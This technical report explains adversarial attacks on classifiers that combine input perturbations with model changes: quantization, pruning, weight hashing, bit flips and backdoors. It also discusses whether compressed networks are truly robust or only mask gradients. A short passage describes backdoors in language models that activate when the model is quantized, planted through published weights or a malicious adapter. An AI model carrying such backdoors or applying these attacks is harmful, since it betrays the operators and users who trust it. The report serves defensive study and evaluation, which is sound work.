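# Adversarial attacks that combine input perturbations with changes to the model

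## Input perturbations, model compression and deployment

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known kind changes the input. For example, an attacker alters an image too slightly for a person to notice, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Researchers have studied such attacks for more than a decade, nearly always with the model held fixed. In practice, models also change. Their owners compress them to fit on phones, compilers rewrite them for particular chips, faults corrupt their numbers in memory, and sometimes attackers tamper with them. This report covers attacks that combine input perturbations with changes like these.

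### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

An image classifier is a function with two arguments. One is the input $x$, the image written out as a list of numbers; a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, three per pixel. The other is $\theta$, the weights: the numbers, often many millions, that training sets. The network computes in layers, as Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, explain for engineers new to the field. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer yields one score $z_i$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

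$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how far the prediction is from the correct label $y$. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. During training, backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives through a network, gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. The training software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this for each batch of data.

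The same algorithm can differentiate the loss with respect to the input $x$, with $\theta$ held fixed. The resulting gradient, $\nabla_x L$, shows whether slightly raising each number in the image would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Anyone who can compute this gradient can use it to alter the image and make the prediction worse.

### Adversarial examples

An input perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, chosen to make a model err. When it succeeds, $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example. The most common definition of "small" requires $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$ for every component $i$, also written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. For pixel values stored in 8 bits and scaled to run from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 8/255 lets each value move by at most eight of its 256 levels.

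*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effect of small perturbations to linearity. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ by $w \cdot \delta$. If each input can change by at most $\epsilon$, the shift is largest when $\delta_i$ is $+\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the sum then moves by $\epsilon m n$. For 150,528 inputs, with $m$ and $\epsilon$ both 0.01, it moves by about 15, although no single input has changed by more than 0.01. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the sum by about 0.04 if all the weights have magnitude 0.01.

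Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, with the gradient standing in for the weights. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack computes one gradient and moves every input value up or down by the full $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, a pixel value of 0.50 becomes 0.53 or 0.47.

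FGSM relies on the loss continuing to rise in the same direction over the whole step, which a curved loss may not do. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings the result back within the bound. If the bound caps the change to each component, the projection clips every value to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. With $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a value that starts at 0.50 and whose gradient stays positive moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, then stops. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the bound and often repeat the attack from several such points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues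 (2017) conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much more damaging inputs than PGD does, though they allowed for isolated exceptions. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. Withstanding PGD is good evidence that a model is robust, but does not prove it.

Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, instead of fixing epsilon and raising the loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) take this approach in *Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems*. One of the two methods they build on, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), alters only the most influential pixels. JSMA also needs gradients.

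### Who can compute the gradient

FGSM and PGD need the weights, so it matters what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the usual terms. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it, and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Gray-box cases lie between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that making it tests a system against the worst case.

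A black-box attacker, who can't compute the target model's gradients, can train a substitute model, run PGD on it, and send the resulting images to the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it can succeed because different models often misclassify the same adversarial example. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Tale of Two Models* that the version of a model that runs on a phone or camera may be much easier to obtain than the original, which its owner might keep in the cloud.

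### Adversarial training

A leading defence is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The attacker's inner problem is to find the worst perturbation for the current weights, and the defender's outer problem is to find weights for which even the worst perturbation does little harm. In practice, the training software runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed copies. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a method that needed less computation, which gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images.

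Robust training takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations to every update. Hao and colleagues note that engineers therefore typically apply it only to the full-precision original, on powerful servers. Users then receive a modified copy of the hardened model.

### From the reference model to the deployed model

The reference model is the original software model, which is usually full-precision and is normally the one that developers test. The deployed model is the version in use. A model change is any difference between the two, whether the owner, the hardware or an attacker caused it.

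Most changes that a model's owner makes save memory and energy. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) estimates that, on the chips it considers, fetching one 32-bit number from main memory takes about 700 times as much energy as adding two such numbers. A phone that must fetch tens of millions of weights for every image would therefore use less energy if the weights were fewer or stored in fewer bits.

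**Quantization** makes them shorter. Developers usually train weights as 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers; quantization replaces them with small integers and a shared step size $s$. In the simplest form, the stored integer and the value it represents are

$$q = \text{clamp}\big(\text{round}(w/s),\, q_{\min},\, q_{\max}\big), \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot q$$

If the step size is 0.1 and a weight is 0.34, dividing gives 3.4, rounding gives 3, and multiplying back gives 0.3. The error is 0.04, and rounding error never exceeds half a step, which here is 0.05. Clamping can cause larger errors. Signed 4-bit integers run from −8 to 7, so at this step size a weight of 1.2 becomes 0.7. A larger step would cover a wider range of weights but round them more coarsely. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) discusses this trade-off at length. It estimates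 that moving from 32 bits to 8 reduces memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

Engineers commonly also quantize activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. Activations depend on the input, so rounding them can also alter the effect of an attacker's perturbation. With a rounding step of 0.1, a change from 0.26 to 0.34 disappears because both values round to 0.3, but a change from 0.34 to 0.36 grows to 0.1 because the values round to 0.3 and 0.4.

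A model can be quantized in two ways. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model without training it further. Quantization-aware training, reviewed in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. The software keeps full-precision weights, rounds a copy for each prediction, and updates the originals. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which would stop all learning, so the usual method, called the straight-through estimator, treats rounding as the identity function when computing gradients. An attacker who differentiates through a quantized model encounters the same zero derivatives. These can cause gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients are useless to the attack, although adversarial inputs still exist.

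Even a quantized model may behave differently in the laboratory and on the device. Nagel and colleagues describe how developers often simulate integer arithmetic in floating point on ordinary hardware, because that is much easier than testing on the target chip. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) likewise describes a scheme that uses floating point in training and integers in deployment. The scheme is designed to keep the two closely matched, but their results may not be identical.

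**Pruning** removes weights. Han and colleagues train a network, delete every connection whose weight falls below a threshold, and then retrain the remaining weights to compensate. Because of this retraining, a pruned model can differ from its reference model in all its weights, not just those set to zero. Unstructured pruning deletes small weights individually, wherever they occur. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or layers, which leaves a smaller but ordinary network that standard hardware runs quickly. Tasou and colleagues describe a compromise that keeps a fixed number of weights in each group, such as two in every four.

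**Weight sharing** keeps all the connections but makes many of them use the same number. In HashedNets, the design of Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick*, a hash function (a fixed rule that scatters its inputs about evenly over a set of buckets) assigns each connection to a bucket, and every connection in a bucket uses that bucket's value. For the connection between units $i$ and $j$,

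$$V_{ij} = w_{h(i,j)}$$

where $h$ is the hash function and $w$ the short list of stored values. The full version also flips some signs by a second hash function. In their illustration, 24 connections share six stored numbers. The device can recompute the rule whenever it needs it, so the assignments take no storage. Chen and colleagues train the shared values directly, which makes a hashed network a separately trained model rather than a rounded copy of an existing one. This matters for any comparison between the two.

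The last step is **compilation**, which translates the network from the framework in which developers wrote it into machine code for a given chip. *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026) divides the work into three stages. The front end turns the model into a graph of operations. The middle end simplifies the graph by computing constant expressions in advance, removing operations that do not affect the output, and fusing neighbouring ones so that intermediate results do not have to be written to memory and read back. The back end generates the machine code. Some compilers also quantize the model. Without quantization, compilation should not change the mathematical function, but the outputs can still differ very slightly because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition.

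### Backdoors and bit flips

Attackers can also change the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that they later set off with a trigger such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. In the classic version, the attacker adds images with the pattern to the training data, all with a label of the attacker's choosing, and the model learns to associate the pattern with that label. The model behaves normally on images without the trigger, so its owner has little reason to suspect it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers who control the weights or the training code can plant backdoors in other ways. A trigger may look like an adversarial perturbation, since both are added to an input, but it works only because someone prepared the model beforehand, whereas an adversarial perturbation exploits the model as the attacker finds it.

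A bit flip is a cruder change, in which a single 0 in memory becomes a 1, or the reverse. Hardware faults cause some flips, and attackers can cause others, for instance by reading neighbouring rows of memory so rapidly that the disturbance alters stored charge. The damage depends on which bit flips. Suppose a device stores the weight 0.3 from the earlier example as the 8-bit integer 3, or 00000011. Flipping the last bit gives 2, and the weight becomes 0.2. Flipping the first bit, which carries the sign, gives −125, and the weight becomes −12.5. An attacker needs access to a device's memory to flip its bits, but can send one adversarial image to many devices at once. Hao and colleagues note that checksums on the stored weights can counter bit-flip attacks.

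### Clean accuracy

Operators usually judge whether a deployed model still matches the original by its clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs that it classifies correctly. Developers of compression methods aim to preserve this accuracy. Han and colleagues, for example, counted a network as successfully pruned when it was much smaller and no less accurate. Clean accuracy is easy to measure because it needs only a labelled test set, and it gives a single number to compare across versions. This simplicity matters when a model has many versions. Hao and colleagues report that Facebook's models ran on more than 2,000 different chip designs, and that such a company may need thousands of adapted versions of each model. Because those versions score much like the original, operators typically validate and debug only the original.

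Two models with similar accuracy can behave differently. If each classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, they could fail on entirely different images, so that exactly one of them is right on 200 images. The test set also contains no adversarial inputs. Liu and colleagues express the aim of compression as $f(Wx) \approx f(\varphi(W)x)$, where $W$ is the original weight matrix, $\varphi(W)$ the compressed one and $f$ the activation function. This condition applies to ordinary inputs $x$ and puts no comparable limit on how differently $W$ and $\varphi(W)$ may act on a perturbation $\delta$ that an attacker has chosen.

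## What counts as a combined attack

In a combined attack, an attacker perturbs the input to a model that may differ from the reference model. Let $D$ be the set of input perturbations available to the attacker, for example every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, and let $M$ be the set of models that might be running. $M$ could contain a single quantized copy, a company's thousand adapted versions, or every network whose weights lie within some distance of the reference weights $\theta_0$. The attacker picks $\delta$ from $D$. The owner or the attacker picks $\theta$ from $M$, or the hardware determines it. The attack succeeds if the model $\theta$ errs on $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original input. Here $\theta$ stands for everything about the running model that affects its output, including how it rounds activations.

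If $M$ contains only $\theta_0$, the attacker can change only the input, as in most robustness studies. If $D$ contains only zero, the attacker can change only the model.

### Two problems called "multi-factor"

The word "multi-factor" can refer to two different optimization problems, depending on who picks $\theta$. Liu and colleagues use it for attacks on a network that its owner has already compressed. The owner settles the compression $\varphi$ before the attacker starts, and the attacker optimizes only the input:

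$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad F_{\varphi(\theta_0)}(x+\delta) = y^*$$

Here $F_\theta(x)$ is the label that model $\theta$ gives to $x$, and $y^*$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. Mathematically, an attack on a compressed network is an ordinary input attack on a different network. Liu and colleagues argue that the smallest perturbation that fools the compressed network is unlikely to be the smallest one that fools the original, so they include the compression in the gradient calculation.

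Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, let the attacker choose the weights as well, with a separate bound on each:

$$\max_{\|\theta-\theta_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon_w} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_x} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

This is a joint perturbation. Tsai and colleagues call robustness to one kind of change "singular" and robustness to both at once "non-singular".

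In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020) pose the joint problem over many target inputs, with one set of altered weights for all of them and a separate perturbation for each. This matches what an attacker can usually do, since the same weights process every image. An evaluation that searches for new worst-case weights for each image gives the attacker more freedom. Pang and colleagues also bound the weights differently, by limiting how much the altered model's predictions change on other inputs, because an attacker who wants to go unnoticed can't have the model fail everywhere.

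Some attackers can't choose the running model and don't know which one it is. They need a single perturbation that works on most of $M$:

$$\max_{\delta \in D} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim M} \big[ L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \big]$$

An adversarial image meant for thousands of different phones is a case of this kind.

Results for one of these problems don't carry over to the others. In particular, evidence that compressed networks resist input attacks is little help in judging how well they resist an attacker who can choose the weights.

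### The joint worst case

An attacker who may change both factors, but may also leave either alone, can always do at least as much damage as an attacker limited to one. In symbols, if $\theta_0 \in M$ and $0 \in D$, then

$$\max_{\theta \in M,\, \delta \in D} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\ge\; \max\Big\{ \max_{\delta \in D} L(\theta_0, x+\delta, y),\; \max_{\theta \in M} L(\theta, x, y) \Big\}$$

The joint attacks include every input-only attack, which leaves the weights at $\theta_0$, and every weight-only attack, which sets $\delta = 0$. The best joint attack is therefore at least as strong as the best attack of either kind.

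This inequality holds for exact maxima, which a real attack such as PGD may miss. If a joint attack does less damage than an input-only attack with the same $\epsilon$, the search has failed, and the result is not evidence of robustness. The inequality also permits equality, so it doesn't show that weight changes increase the damage. It doesn't cover compression by the owner, because $M$ then contains only $\varphi(\theta_0)$ and the attacker can't go back to $\theta_0$. Compression may therefore make a network harder to attack, as Liu and colleagues report for hash-compressed networks.

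### Adding up and interacting

The extra damage from a combined attack depends on whether the two changes only add up or also interact. Suppose a model with weights $w = (0.6, −0.4)$ receives the input $x = (1, 1)$, computes the score $w \cdot x$, and outputs "yes" if the score is positive. The attacker may change each input value by up to 0.15 and each weight by up to 0.05.

| Worst change to | Weights | Input | Score |
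|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0.6, −0.4) | (1, 1) | 0.20 |
| the input | (0.6, −0.4) | (0.85, 1.15) | 0.05 |
| the weights | (0.55, −0.45) | (1, 1) | 0.10 |
| both | (0.55, −0.45) | (0.85, 1.15) | −0.05 |

The worst input change lowers the value with the positive weight and raises the one with the negative weight. The worst weight change lowers both weights, because both inputs are positive. Neither flips the answer alone, but together they do. Writing $\eta$ for the weight change and expanding the product shows why:

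$$(w+\eta)\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta + \eta\cdot x + \eta\cdot\delta$$

The input change contributes $w\cdot\delta = -0.15$ and the weight change contributes $\eta\cdot x = -0.10$. Only the cross term $\eta\cdot\delta$ depends on both changes, and here it is $(-0.05)(-0.15) + (-0.05)(0.15) = 0$, so they do not interact. The score crosses the threshold because their separate effects add up to a drop of 0.25.

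A third input is enough to produce an interaction. With weights (0.6, −0.2, −0.2), input (1, 1, 1) and the same limits, the score again starts at 0.2. Each change alone now lowers it by 0.15, but together they lower it by 0.3075. The extra 0.0075 is the interaction, which is small because it is the product of two small bounds, 0.05 and 0.15. Such effects can be larger in deep networks. Tsai and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far a deep network's scores can move. It contains terms that multiply the input bound by the weight bound, so it allows for an interaction but doesn't prove that one occurs.

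Anyone claiming an interaction must also specify the scale on which effects are measured. In the two-input example, the changes do not interact on the scale of scores, but they appear to interact strongly on the scale of errors, because neither change causes an error alone and the two together cause one. Attack success rates count errors, so they can be misleading in the same way.

An experiment by Bai, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, illustrates the difficulty. They attacked an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Adding bounded noise and shifting pixels slightly, without changing the weights, made the model assign 70.5% of the test images to a class the attacker chose. Flipping a few bits of the weights as a second step raised this to 89.2%. Optimizing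 the flips and the input changes together instead raised it to 95.2%, with only 10 flips among 88 million bits.

The flips had little effect on unperturbed images. Clean accuracy fell from 69.5% to 68.6% in the joint version, and Bai and colleagues tuned the two-step version to have similar clean accuracy. The flips therefore added far more to the input attack than they achieved alone, which is an interaction when measured by success rates. But the flips could have produced the same success rates by raising every image's target-class score slightly, if many perturbed images were already just below the threshold. The scores would be needed to tell whether this happened.

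### Who changes the model, and when

The taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute (Vassilev et al., 2025), lists six capabilities an attacker may have, including control of the training data, the model and the test inputs. The list omits changes that the model's owner makes, and NIST leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to traditional cybersecurity. Combined attacks can involve an owner's change or an attack on the platform, so it makes sense to sort them by who changes the model and when.

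In the simplest arrangement, the owner compresses the model and the attacker adapts to the result. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the compressed and uncompressed networks and to the training and test data. An attacker may need much less access. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes a transfer attack on 8-bit models running on real hardware, in which the attacker uses a single set of 50,000 queries to train a substitute model. Competing black-box attacks succeeded more often but needed thousands of queries for every image.

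An attacker can instead exploit the difference between versions by looking for inputs that the deployed model gets wrong and the reference model gets right. A developer who checks such an input on the reference model will see nothing wrong. The strongest form of DIVA, the differential attack of Hao and colleagues, needs the weights of both models. An attacker who has only the deployed model has to reconstruct an approximate reference model, and one who has neither set of weights has to reconstruct both models.

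A malicious supplier can plant a backdoor in a model's weights that activates when the owner compresses the model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a language model that behaves well at full precision and badly once a user quantizes it. The attacker cannot access the model after the download or control when or how users quantize it. The paper distinguishes an outsider, who can only target common quantization methods, from an insider at a vendor or integrator, who knows the method in advance.

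Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, give the attacker even less control. The attacker supplies only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits a trusted base model to a task. The attacker can test quantization methods on a copy of the base model, but can't alter the victim's base model, quantization or inputs, and doesn't know the victim's settings.

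Neither of these attacks needs a perturbed input. The adapter of Li and colleagues misbehaves only on certain inputs, such as requests about a controlled substance, but ordinary users write those requests. Under the definition above, both are attacks on the model alone. The attacker makes one change to the model, and the owner completes the attack by making another. They would be combined attacks in the full sense if the hidden behaviour also required a trigger. They still matter here because tests on the reference model alone won't reveal them.

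An attacker needs some access to the machine to alter a model while it runs. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) plants a backdoor by disturbing memory that a computer's main processor shares with its graphics processor. It assumes that the attacker already runs a program on the same computer, knows the model and its software, and can briefly pause the victim's program. Averaged over six configurations, the backdoor worked on 88.9% of inputs with the trigger, and accuracy on clean inputs was 86.3%. Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights and their location in memory and has a few hundred clean images, but no training data.

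*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes an attack that requires running code on a graphics processor shared with the victim, with its memory error correction switched off. One bit flip was enough to cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. The inputs were ordinary, so this was an attack on the model alone.

Attackers can also control the weights without touching the device, by supplying the model themselves. Pang and colleagues assume an attacker who forges a model, gets a victim to adopt it, and later sends it perturbed inputs.

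### Hard cases

A classic backdoor with a trigger is a combined attack. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data. Pang and colleagues suggest thinking of the trigger as a universal perturbation, a single $\delta$ that works on any input. Many triggers are large, so $D$ has to allow patches as well as bounded noise. For example, the square patches that Bai and colleagues compare their method against cover about a tenth of the image.

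Their own trigger changes pixel values by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, apart from slight shifts in position. It also resembles an ordinary adversarial perturbation, since on ImageNet the input changes often worked without any bit flips. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the full attack succeeded 94.1% of the time when pixel changes were limited to 0.04, but only 10.4% of the time when they were limited to 0.01. The lower rate is close to what would be measured without an attack, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class.

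Not every bit-flip attack uses a trigger. *Aegis* (2023) contrasts two attacks that use one with TA-LBF, which makes the model misclassify one particular unaltered image. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) derives both a single-image attack and a triggered attack from the same general formulation. Of these attacks, only those that use a trigger are combined attacks.

Random hardware noise is a fault rather than an attack, because nobody chooses it, but it can be part of a combined attack if someone sends perturbed inputs to a noisy device. The natural measure is then the average effect over the noise, which can be much milder than the worst case. Suppose that in the two-input example each weight is independently off by +0.05 or −0.05, with equal probability. Noise alone never flips the answer, since the score stays at 0.10 or above, and neither does the perturbed input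 alone, which leaves the score at 0.05. When they are combined, the answer flips if both weights drop, which happens one time in four. Noise can also hurt the attacker. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that disturbing memory also flips bits that the attacker didn't plan to flip, which unpredictably reduces the backdoor's success rate and the model's accuracy.

An attack counts as combined only if it also changes the model, however many kinds of input perturbation it uses. NIST mentions attacks that perturb all of a model's input types at once, such as images and text. These enlarge $D$ but leave the model fixed. The attack by Bai and colleagues uses both noise and pixel shifts, but it counts as combined because it also flips bits in the model.

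Poisoning training data without a trigger attacks only the model. The attacker adds training samples that make the finished model misclassify a few chosen inputs, and leaves those inputs unaltered. If the poisoning happens before the owner tests the model, the owner tests and deploys the same poisoned weights. The model has then changed only relative to the one that clean data would have produced, which the owner may never have had. The same applies to a backdoor planted during training. For these attacks, $\theta_0$ has to mean the clean model, as it does for Pang and colleagues. Comparing the deployed model with the tested one will not expose the attack.

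## Real robustness and hidden gradients in compressed models

Several studies have found compressed classifiers harder to attack than the originals. Compression may have made the compressed classifiers more robust, or it may have made their gradients less useful to the attacks without removing the adversarial inputs. The second effect is called gradient masking. The difference matters when deploying a compressed model, because attackers can often work around gradient masking.

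### Hash-compressed networks under attack

Liu and colleagues, who posed the multi-factor problem in 2018, studied it on hashed networks, in which many connections share each stored weight. The weight $V^l_{ij}$ on the connection from unit $j$ in layer $l$ to unit $i$ in the next takes its stored value from the hash function $h$ and its sign from a second one, $\xi$:

$$V^l_{ij} = \xi^l(i,j)\, w^l_{h^l(i,j)}, \qquad z^{l+1}_i = \sum_j V^l_{ij}\, a^l_j, \qquad a^{l+1}_i = f(z^{l+1}_i)$$

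Here $z$ is a unit's weighted sum, $f$ the activation function and $a$ the unit's output. Backpropagation starts at the last layer, where the error term for class $i$ is $e_i = p_i - y_i$: the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class, or minus 0 for any other. It then passes the errors down through the same weights until it reaches the input:

$$e^l_j = f'(z^l_j) \sum_i V^l_{ij}\, e^{l+1}_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i V^1_{ij}\, e^2_i$$

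Liu and colleagues' hardware-oriented fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of this gradient's sign. It is ordinary FGSM applied to the compressed network. Weight sharing complicates training, since each stored value collects gradients from every connection that uses it, but it doesn't make the input gradient harder to compute.

Their other attack adapts the saliency-map method, JSMA, in the same way. For a target class $t$, it gives pixel $i$ the score

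$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \, \Big| \sum_{o \ne t} \frac{\partial F_o}{\partial x_i} \Big|$$

where $F_o$ is the network's output for class $o$. The score is zero if raising the pixel would lower the target's output or raise the total for the other classes. The attack alters the pixels with the highest scores. Both attacks start with a small change and enlarge it until the label changes or they reach a preset limit.

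Liu and colleagues ran these attacks on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, using a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Compression barely changed clean accuracy, which was 99.29% for the uncompressed network, 99.25% for one with an eighth as many stored weights, and 99.13% for one with a sixty-fourth. At every $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.5, FGSM succeeded less often on the hashed networks than on the uncompressed one, and its success rate fell further with more compression. The saliency-map attack showed a similar trend. Liu and colleagues had expected compression to make the attacks succeed more often.

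### Larger weights and smaller gradients

Their explanation is that a heavily hashed network has few distinct weight values, and training compensates by making them larger. The range of the weights roughly doubled at a compression of 1/16 and quadrupled at 1/64. Larger weights produce larger scores, which push the softmax probability of the chosen class towards 1. This shrinks the error terms $p_i - y_i$ towards zero, and the input gradient with them. In the uncompressed network, about 68% of the gradients lay between $10^{-10}$ and 1, but in the 1/64 network only about 19% did. The share between $10^{-25}$ and $10^{-15}$ rose from about 1% to about 32%.

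Liu and colleagues then turned the effect into a defence called gradient inhibition, which pushes every weight in a layer away from zero by the same amount:

$$w \leftarrow w + \tau \, \text{sign}(w)$$

The owner applies the defense after training, typically to the last fully connected layer, without retraining. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, raising $\tau$ from 0 to 0.1 cut the average attack success rate from 87.99% to 4.77%. For the uncompressed network, the rate fell from 95.81% to 1.24%. On CIFAR-10, the average over four networks fell from 86.74% to 4.64%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. These tests used only FGSM and its hashed version as attacks.

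The MNIST figure can't measure real robustness if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for this dataset. An $\epsilon$ of 0.5 then lets the attacker turn every pixel mid-grey, which makes all the images identical. The network has to give the grey image some label, and no digit makes up more than about 11% of the MNIST test set, so the attacker succeeds on at least 88% of images without computing any gradients. FGSM, at 4.77%, found adversarial inputs for about one in twenty of the images that have them. This minimum of 88% applies to every network, compressed or not, so at this $\epsilon$ the true success rates of any two networks can differ by at most about 12 points.

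### How saturation misleads a sign-based attack

Small gradients can stop FGSM because computer arithmetic has limited precision. Their size doesn't otherwise matter, since FGSM uses only their signs, so a component of $10^{-9}$ moves a pixel as far as a component of 1 does.

Take a network whose score for the correct class exceeds the runner-up's by 20, with all other classes far behind. (The literature calls these scores, before the softmax, logits.) The runner-up's probability is $e^{-20}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and the correct class has the rest. If $c_j$ and $r_j$ are the rates at which pixel $j$ raises the correct score and the runner-up's, the exact gradient is

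$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9} \, (r_j - c_j)$$

But 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the software rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1 and its error term becomes 0. The runner-up's probability isn't rounded to 0, because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near zero. The attacker therefore gets $2 \times 10^{-9} \, r_j$, without the correct class's term. If $r_j$ is 0.1 and $c_j$ is 0.3, the exact gradient is negative and the computed one is positive. FGSM then raises a pixel that it should have lowered, which widens the correct class's lead.

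This error begins at a margin of about 17. Above a margin of about 104, the runner-up's probability also rounds to zero, the whole gradient vanishes, and FGSM returns the original image. Gradients below $10^{-10}$, which made up about four fifths of those in the 1/64 network, probably come mostly from margins above 20. The saliency-map attack is also vulnerable to rounding if it differentiates probabilities. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the two factors in $S_i$ have the same size, and the score is the square of the target's derivative. A derivative of $10^{-25}$ squares to $10^{-50}$, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number.

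Liu and colleagues' explanation of the small gradients is plausible, but it explains only why the attacks got weaker. It gives no reason to think that adversarial inputs became rarer or needed larger perturbations.

### A retest with a different attack

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a close relative of gradient inhibition in *Defending DNN Adversarial Attacks with Pruning and Logits Augmentation*. They pruned a network and then multiplied every weight in its last layer by a constant $\tau$. Apart from any effect of biases, this multiplies all the scores by the same positive number and keeps their order, so the network gives every image, adversarial or not, the same label as before. The multiplication therefore can't make the network more robust, and if it lowers attack success, that must be because the attack has become worse at finding adversarial images.

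Their success rates on 1,000 MNIST images were:

| Attack | Original | Pruned | Pruned and multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 45.6% | 20.2% | 1.1% |
| Targeted FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 12.0% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| C&W | 99.6% | 97.0% | 95.9% |

The untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, nearly stopped working. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, was almost unaffected because it works on differences between scores and doesn't use the softmax. It looks for a small perturbation instead of using a fixed $\epsilon$, so its success rate isn't directly comparable with FGSM's. Its perturbations were not especially large, though, with an average Euclidean length of 2.5 on the multiplied network, against 2.28 for FGSM at an $\epsilon$ of 0.1.

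Saturation also explains why targeted FGSM hardly changed. A targeted attack computes the loss against its target label, to which a confident network assigns a probability near zero. The error term for that label is close to −1 and the term for the current label is close to 1, so neither vanishes.

On CIFAR-10, the multiplication cut the success of untargeted FGSM from 80.9% to 25.0%, and that of C&W only from 85.0% to 83.9%. The average length of FGSM's perturbations fell to 26% of its former value at all three settings of $\epsilon$. FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full $\epsilon$, so a drop this large means a large share of the gradients had become exactly zero. The success of a targeted iterative attack rose from 19.3% to 41.2%. The network's real robustness had not changed, but its measured robustness went up or down depending on the attack.

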